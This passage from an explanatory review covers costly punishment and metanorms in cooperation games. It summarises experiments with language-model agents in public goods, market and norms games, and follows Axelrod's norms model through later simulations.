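| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 43.2 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
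| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 47.5 |

The reasoning models contributed less than the others, but they did not consistently avoid sanctions. Three of the five chose the group with sanctions less than half the time, while o3-mini at medium effort chose it in every round. GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model, chose it less often than two of the reasoning models did. The models are now old, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once each.

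Punishment caused large losses in some groups. Agents using the high-effort version of o3-mini contributed more than those using the other reasoning models, but they earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. They lost about 10.5 tokens each per round to punishment. GPT-4o's agents never punished and earned the most.

All the models used rewards more than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models do not understand deterrence. A simpler explanation is that agents have good reason to prefer rewards if rewards can keep contributions high, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four.

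### Models that punish the wrong players

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model play the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had used. Punishment raised average contributions in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens in Teo's human benchmark, but slightly lowered them for every size of model. In the table, a positive number in the last column means that agents who contributed more received more punishment.

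| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more than low contributors. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, but its contributions still did not rise.

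Revenge does not seem to explain the pattern. The amount of punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to how much it gave in the next. Two of the three models already had a strong tendency to punish high contributors in round 1, before anyone had been punished. Teo describes this as a reflex that picks out the most conspicuous contributor. The 7-billion-parameter model does not fit this explanation, because it punished low contributors more in round 1 and high contributors more over the whole game.

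The pattern also changed a lot when Teo described the fines in different words, such as "deduction" or "fee". In addition, the program that read the models' answers recorded any answer it could not parse as no punishment. The finding that punishment failed to raise contributions is more reliable than the finding about whom the models punished, because it held for all six model sizes. But all of these models are small compared with current ones and may have failed to follow the rules of the game.

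### Do agents write punishment into their own rules?

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared two ways of making rules for groups of six agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. In one, the agents proposed rules every ten turns and adopted them by majority vote. In the other, a search program tested many sets of rules in advance and imposed the best one.

In the public goods game, the search found a set of rules that told agents to contribute all ten of their tokens and to spend 1 token punishing anyone who contributed less. The agents that voted on their own rules never proposed paying to punish one another in any of 30 runs, but only the 10 runs that used the public goods game included that move. The voting agents did adopt other sanctions, including a 5% penalty for contributions below a minimum, but none of their rules required an individual agent to pay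 to punish another.

Niranjani and colleagues scored each group on productivity, survival and harm. They then lowered the multiplier applied to the common pool without changing the rules the search had found.

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Rules found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

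Punishment can enforce a harmful rule as effectively as a useful one. At a multiplier of 0.75, each token contributed returns less than a token to the group, so contributing makes everyone poorer. The rules from the search still required full contributions and punished agents that held back, and their result went from the best to the worst.

Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the search's initial advantage to punishment, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of punishment from the effect of the instruction to contribute everything. If agents obey that instruction, nobody has to punish. Running the experiment with the same instruction but no punishment would show how much the fines added.

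### Preventing defection instead of punishing it

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared fines with other ways of protecting cooperation. Its market had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3, each told to care only about its own total score. Each agent produced one good and had to trade for the two others it needed. An agent could defect by accepting goods and delivering nothing in return. From round 51 on, the researchers added programs that always defected, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders.

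The scores below are totals of the average score per round of the honest agents.

| Added to the market | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choice of trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends defectors | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Nothing except communication | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
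| Binding contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paid fines | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The mediator did best because it made defection impossible in any trade that both agents handed over to it. Fines, which took 1 unit from the punisher and 3 from the target, did worst, and under them the honest agents scored 43% less than they did with communication alone.

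Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to agents leaving punishment to others. That can explain why fines failed to stop the defectors, but not why the market did so much worse than one without fines. If nobody had used the fines, scores should have been about the same. Scores were also 41% lower in the first 50 rounds, before any of the programmed defectors had arrived. It seems more likely that honest agents were fining each other, or that the threat of fines discouraged them from trading. Knowing the share of utility lost directly to fines would help settle this.

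Each market ran only once, so a repeat could easily change the order of the middle rows. The gap between the mediator and paid fines is much larger, which supports preventing defection where a market's rules allow it. However, players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma have no mediator.

Costly punishment helped one of three language models in a 2024 study by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes. Populations of agents played a donor game, in which one agent gives up resources and another receives twice as much. Successful agents passed their strategies on to the next generation. Adding costly punishment raised the average score of populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already the most cooperative without it, but did not help those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. As in the 50-round games with people, costly punishment may help mainly in groups that cooperate well enough to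 need little of it.

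## Who punishes those who do not punish?

Fines can keep a group cooperating only if somebody is willing to give up points to impose them. Everybody gains when a group gets rid of a defector, but only the players who fined the defector lose points doing it. A cooperator who leaves the fining to others, called a second-order free rider, therefore does better than one who helps. If imposing a fine takes 1 point from the punisher and 10% of partners defect, a punisher scores 0.1 points a round less than a second-order free rider. The gap shrinks as defectors become rarer, but the punisher never scores higher. Second-order free riders can therefore replace the punishers, leaving nobody to deter defection.

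The problem does not arise in the same form between two players who stay together, because neither can leave the punishing to someone else, and a player who reforms its partner gets the benefit itself. It returns when players keep changing partners, as in the experiment by Dreber and colleagues, where subjects who never paid to fine anyone still benefited when others did.

### Axelrod's norms game

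In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Axelrod simulated a group to see whether a norm against defection could survive when punishment was voluntary and lowered the punisher's own payoff. He defined a norm as a way of acting that people usually follow and often punish others for not following.

The game has 20 players. Each has a boldness and a vengefulness, both set between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/7. Every player gets four chances to defect. At each chance, the computer draws a number S between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any particular player will see the defection. The player knows S and defects if its boldness is greater than S. Each player who sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness.

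A defector gains 3 points and costs every other player 1. Each punishment takes 9 points from the defector and costs the punisher 2.

Suppose Alice has a boldness of 4/7, or about 0.57, and S is 0.4. She defects. Eight of the 19 other players see her, and three of those eight punish her.

| Player | Calculation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 − (3 × 9) | −24 |
| Each of the 3 punishers | −1 − 2 | −3 |
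| Each of the other 16 players | −1 | −1 |

The group loses 49 points in total, 16 from the defection and 33 from the punishments.

Alice's boldness is fixed, so she does not learn from the punishments, but they make her strategy less likely to survive. After the four chances, players who score at least one standard deviation above the average get two copies in the next generation, players at least that far below it get none, and the rest get one. Random mutations change about one trait per generation. If Alice's strategy disappears, the 16 players who did not punish her benefit as much as the three who did.

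Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each. Two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two with little of either, and one with low boldness and high vengefulness. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse. The evidence was thin, but Galan and Izquierdo (2005) confirmed his conclusion in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, where the norm collapsed in nearly all of 1,000 runs of a million generations each.

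The collapse typically happens in three steps:

1. While many players are vengeful, bold players lose the most points and die out.
2. Vengeful players pay to punish the few remaining defections, so they lose ground to cooperators who do not.
3. A mutation produces a bold player, who meets little punishment and spreads.

### Adding a metanorm

Axelrod then added a metanorm, a practice of punishing those who fail to punish a defector. If a player sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the 18 remaining players notices this with the same probability S. Those who notice punish that player with a probability equal to their own vengefulness, which again lowers the punisher's score by 2 points and the target's by 9.

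In the example, five players saw Alice defect and didn't punish her, which saved them 2 points each. If the average vengefulness is 3/7, each of them can now expect to be punished about three times and lose about 28 points, far more than they saved.

These extra punishments lower the group's total score by about 170 points, in response to a defection that gained Alice 3 points. The loss is much smaller once the metanorm works, because if everyone is fully vengeful, every witness punishes the defector and nobody is punished for failing to punish.

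All five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm ended with high vengefulness and low boldness. He concluded that the metanorm can prevent defections "if the initial conditions are favourable enough".

### Why the norm collapses in longer runs

Galan and Izquierdo also ran this version 1,000 times for a million generations each. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had found, but later it usually collapsed. In the long run, the starting conditions did not affect the share of time the game spent in each state. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a short mathematical note, explains that this is because mutation can turn any population into any other.

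One weakness of the norm is that the remaining defections are hard to see. A player who defects gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead. If everyone else is fully vengeful, the expected punishments reduce this lead by 169S, so defecting gives an advantage only if S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%.

A witness who does not punish a defection saves 2 points but expects to lose 9 × 18 × S = 162S, so not punishing is better if S is below about 1.2%. Even in a fully vengeful group, about half of the defections still worth committing are therefore not worth punishing. If boldness falls a little further, forgiving players gain an advantage, and as they spread, not punishing becomes even safer.

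A second weakness appears when nobody defects. The lowest boldness above 0 is 1/7, so in the simulation boldness often falls to 0. Everyone then gets the same score whatever their vengefulness, so vengefulness can drift down by chance, much as unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of tit-for-tat players. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player with a boldness of 1/7 outscores the others on average once their vengefulness is below about 0.36. If vengefulness has drifted that low when a bold mutant appears, defection can spread.

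The group rarely recovers after that. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) point out in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* that a lone vengeful player bears all the losses from enforcement. Suppose one fully vengeful player is in a group with 19 who always defect and never punish. If each player has one chance to defect, the vengeful player loses about 247 points by punishing defections and failures to punish, while each of the others loses only about 59 from its punishments.

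### Small changes that reverse the result

Galan and Izquierdo changed several details of the metanorm game, one at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | The norm collapses much sooner and recovers less often |
| Punishment for lapses, and its cost to the punisher, cut to a tenth | The norm collapses quickly |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | The norm holds in almost all runs |
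| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of players | The norm collapses quickly and almost always |

They consider the smaller punishment for failing to punish more realistic. People may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but seldom at those who failed to complain.

Mahmoud and colleagues reply that the norm will obviously collapse if a player loses 2 points by punishing a defector but only 0.9 points when punished for not doing so. That comparison is incomplete, because up to 18 players can punish the same failure to punish. But even if all of them are fully vengeful, a player does better by not punishing unless S, the chance of being seen, is above 12%, and it is usually lower than that for the defections that remain under a working norm.

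More surprisingly, a larger gain from defecting can help keep vengefulness high. When defecting gains 10 points, a player with a boldness of 1/7 outscores the others once their average vengefulness falls below about 0.92. Defections therefore keep happening, and players who leave them unpunished lose points before vengefulness can drift far. Galan and Izquierdo suggest that a metanorm may work better for rules that people are often tempted to break.

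The long-run result also depends on how the program handles ties. When nobody defects, all players have the same score, which is exactly the cut-off for being copied twice. Galan and Izquierdo copied everyone twice and then removed half the copies at random. In an example from Mahmoud and colleagues, this lowered average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55 in one generation. When they copied each player once instead, only 13% of 1,000 runs ended in collapse, compared with nearly 70% when players were copied twice.

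Copying everyone once seems closer to Axelrod's purpose, since he meant the extra copies to reward players who did better than others. But we can't learn much about real groups from either percentage. The more useful finding is that when no one in a group defects, nothing keeps its members willing to punish.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found that lowering the mutation rate sometimes makes collapse less likely. At a rate of 0.1%, 20 of 50 runs collapsed within 400,000 generations, but at 0.01% none did. Of the rates they compared using only ten runs each, around 0.5% led to collapse most often, in about 80% of runs. Without mutation, some groups ended up both bold and vengeful, with members who kept defecting and punishing each other for it.

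### What if punishing defectors and punishing bystanders are separate traits?

In Axelrod's model, the same trait, vengefulness, determines how often a player punishes defectors and how often it punishes those who fail to punish them. The metanorm depends heavily on this assumption.

Suppose these were two separate traits. A player could then punish every defector it saw but ignore other players' failures to punish. Nobody would punish it for ignoring them, and it would save 2 points whenever somebody else punished such a failure. If there were no failures to punish, it would score the same as everyone else and could spread by drift. Once few players enforced the metanorm, witnesses could safely ignore defectors, and the original problem would return.

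Galan and Izquierdo argue that the norm would probably not last without the link between the two traits. They did not simulate a version with separate traits, but their reasoning is convincing. Adding a rule to punish those who ignore lapses would only create the same problem for the new rule.

The link may still be realistic, since someone who is angry at a cheat may also be angry at people who tolerate cheating. In 1994, Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi proposed a different link, between punishing and cooperating. If players who cooperate more also punish more, second-order free riders cannot exist, but assuming this link avoids the problem instead of solving it.

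*Generalising Axelrod's Metanorms Game through the use of explicit domain-specific norms* (Sengupta, Cranefield and Pitt, 2023) writes the game as three separate rules: do not defect, punish defectors, and punish those who do not punish defectors. Before acting, each agent works out which of its options would break a rule. But a single vengefulness value determines how often it obeys the second and third rules, so this does not test what happens when willingness to punish defectors and willingness to punish non-punishers are separate traits.

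In 100 runs of 100 generations, boldness stayed low, but vengefulness varied more than in Axelrod's results and was sometimes fairly low. Sengupta and colleagues suspect their software caused the difference, because it made an agent punish either all the offenders it had seen or none of them. The runs were too short to show whether the norm would last.

### Learning instead of copying

Axelrod's players copy successful strategies, which requires them to know how bold and vengeful other players are. They can also punish a witness for ignoring a defection, even if they did not see the defection themselves. Mahmoud, Keppens and colleagues removed both assumptions in *Overcoming Omniscience in Axelrod's Model* (2011).

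Their players learn from their own results. Each keeps separate scores for defecting, for punishing and for failing to punish. A player whose total is below average then adjusts its traits by one step of 1/7:

- It becomes less bold if defecting lost it points, and bolder otherwise.
- It becomes less vengeful if punishing cost it more than failing to punish, and more vengeful otherwise.

Players occasionally tried a random strategy. The norm was in place at the end of all 1,000 runs of a million steps, even though players could punish someone for failing to punish a defection only if they had seen the defection themselves.

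The word "otherwise" probably explains part of this success. Suppose the only event in a round is a defection that nobody punishes. The other 19 players each lose 1 point and fall below the average. They have lost no points by punishing or by failing to punish, so the learning rule makes all of them more vengeful. It also makes them bolder, which leads to new defections for them to punish. The rule therefore pushes vengefulness back up where copying would let it drift. A rule that left vengefulness unchanged when there was no evidence either way would be a harder test.

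### Punishing neighbours

In the models so far, any player can meet or observe any other. The results can change when players deal only with their neighbours.

In one network version of the norms game, where players copy successful neighbours, boldness can stay low even without a metanorm. But this depends largely on scores building up over the whole run. If scores are reset every four rounds and players seldom notice defections, the norm collapses as it did in Axelrod's original game.

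Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, found a way for punishers to displace second-order free riders without any metanorm. They placed players on a square grid, where each played a public goods game with its neighbours and tended to copy those who did better. There were four strategies:

| Strategy | Contributes? | Pays to fine defectors? |
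|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Yes | No |
| Moralist | Yes | Yes |
| Defector | No | No |
| Immoralist | No | Yes |

When players meet at random, cooperators outscore moralists and replace them. Defectors then replace the cooperators.

On the grid, cooperators and moralists soon form separate clusters surrounded by defectors. The two groups rarely meet, so cooperators gain little advantage over moralists by saving what moralists spend on fining defectors. Moralists hold out better against the defectors at the edge of their clusters because they fine them. When defectors take ground from the cooperators, moralists then take it from the defectors.

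In one run with a fine that reduced the punisher's payoff as much as the target's, defectors were the most common type after 10 iterations, and cooperators, the second-order free riders, were the most common after 100. By iteration 2,000 the cooperators had disappeared, leaving a large majority of moralists and a few defectors, so stopping the simulation at iteration 100 would have wrongly suggested that second-order free riders win.

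Larger fines can slow the moralists' victory because they eliminate the defectors early. Cooperators and moralists then score the same, and the border between them moves only by chance. Moralists usually still win because they are already in the majority when the defectors disappear, but this can take millions of iterations. A low rate of mutation speeds this up by producing new defectors. As in the metanorm game with a larger gain from defecting, punishers do better when some defectors remain.

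Defectors eliminate everyone else, including moralists, when contributions are multiplied by a small factor and the fine is small compared with what the punisher gives up to impose it. Immoralists usually die out early because they lose payoff both by fining others and by being fined. They survive only when punishers lose very little by imposing fines and there are moralists to exploit.

### When an institution fines the punishers

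An outside institution can change the balance between punishers and second-order free riders, and may do so unintentionally. Governments, for example, often discourage private punishment as vigilantism. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models how such a policy affects cooperation.

The 10,000 players, arranged on a square grid, played a single-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They were unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, punishers who cooperated and paid to fine defectors, or rewarders who cooperated and paid to reward cooperative partners. An institution could target particular types of player and raise or lower each of their payoffs by 1 point.

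| Institution's policy | Cooperation compared with no institution |
|---|---|
| Reward unconditional cooperators | About the same |
| Reward punishers | Higher |
| Reward punishers and rewarders | Highest of the reward policies |
| Fine defectors | Highest of the fining policies |
| Fine rewarders | Lower |
| Fine punishers | Close to zero |

Rewarding punishers directly counters second-order free riding. If punishing lowers the punisher's score by 0.6 points and the institution adds 1 point to each of the punisher's payoffs, the punisher outscores an unconditional cooperator even against a defector. Rewarding unconditional cooperators makes the free riding worse, because it increases their lead over the punishers who protect them.

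Fining punishers makes them earn less than unconditional cooperators, even when there is nobody to punish. As the punishers disappear, defectors no longer face the main threat to them.

These differences appear only if a punishment takes many more points from the defector than from the punisher. When the punisher lost 0.6 points and the defector lost 1 point or less, cooperation fell towards zero under every policy. When the defector lost 3 points, fining defectors worked best of the fining policies, but cooperation still fell to less than a third of its starting level.

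Each game has only one round, so players cannot retaliate by defecting later. They could in a repeated game, so a ban on private fines might do less harm there. The policies that raise cooperation most do not always produce the highest joint score. Nguyen and colleagues find that punishers raise cooperation more than rewarders do, but rewarders raise total payoffs more because rewards do not destroy points.

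### The norms game with language models

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) describes a version of Axelrod's norms game played by seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent either took a test, which earned about 50 points, or cheated, which earned about 30 more. All the agents then learned who had cheated and took turns discussing it. An agent could use its turn to punish another, which took 20 points from the punisher and 90 from the target.

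These payoffs are ten times Axelrod's, except that in the published description cheating takes nothing from the other agents. They therefore have much less reason to stop it than Axelrod's players do.

The prompt gave each agent scores out of 7 for boldness and vengefulness. Groups with high scores on both punished most, but the results varied widely among the ten repetitions. In some, the agents all punished each other, while in others they restrained each other and nobody punished.

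Horiguchi and colleagues report that metanorms emerged from these discussions. Their main example differs from Axelrod's metanorm, which protects punishers by penalising agents who do nothing about cheating. When nearly everyone had cheated, agents punished those who punished cheating, because they saw the punishers as disrupting order. In other cases, a cheat punished an honest agent for attacking another cheat. This behaviour is closer to the revenge and antisocial punishment seen in experiments with people.

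Horiguchi and colleagues also let the traits evolve for 40 generations, with the two highest-scoring agents copied twice. Average boldness and vengefulness fluctuated around middling values, and punishment rose and then levelled off. In another version, short written personalities evolved instead of numerical traits. Cheats soon disappeared in two of the five trials, but cheating remained common in another. A run of 40 generations with seven agents is much too short to rule out the slow collapse that Galan and Izquierdo found.

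Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, used a restaurant setting. Eight agents, in two groups, met for meals and split the bill equally. Each could order a budget meal, which counted as cooperating, or a more expensive one that it preferred. The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies, based on a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson:

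- An easy-going cooperator always cooperates and never punishes.
- A cooperator-punisher always cooperates and punishes defectors.
- A reluctant cooperator defects until somebody punishes it, and then always cooperates without punishing others.
- A moralist always cooperates and punishes defectors, those who do not punish them, and those who do not punish the non-punishers.

After each meal, the agents first decided whether to scold those who had ordered the expensive option, and then whether to punish those who had not joined in the scolding. Each agent then compared its score with a randomly chosen agent's, and was more likely to adopt that agent's strategy if that agent had scored higher.

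Warnakulasuriya and colleagues found that the agents followed their strategies and that punishment led to a cooperative norm across different starting mixes of strategies. But the test was fairly easy, because three of the four strategies always cooperate and the fourth does so permanently after one punishment. There were no unconditional defectors to wear down the punishers. The moralists' instructions also included the metanorm, so the agents did not have to invent it.

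*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that it is not very surprising when language models punish and develop metanorms, because they learned from human writing and the experimenters chose the payoffs. A stronger test would leave punishment of bystanders out of the prompt, make defection hurt the other agents, and include some agents that never reform.
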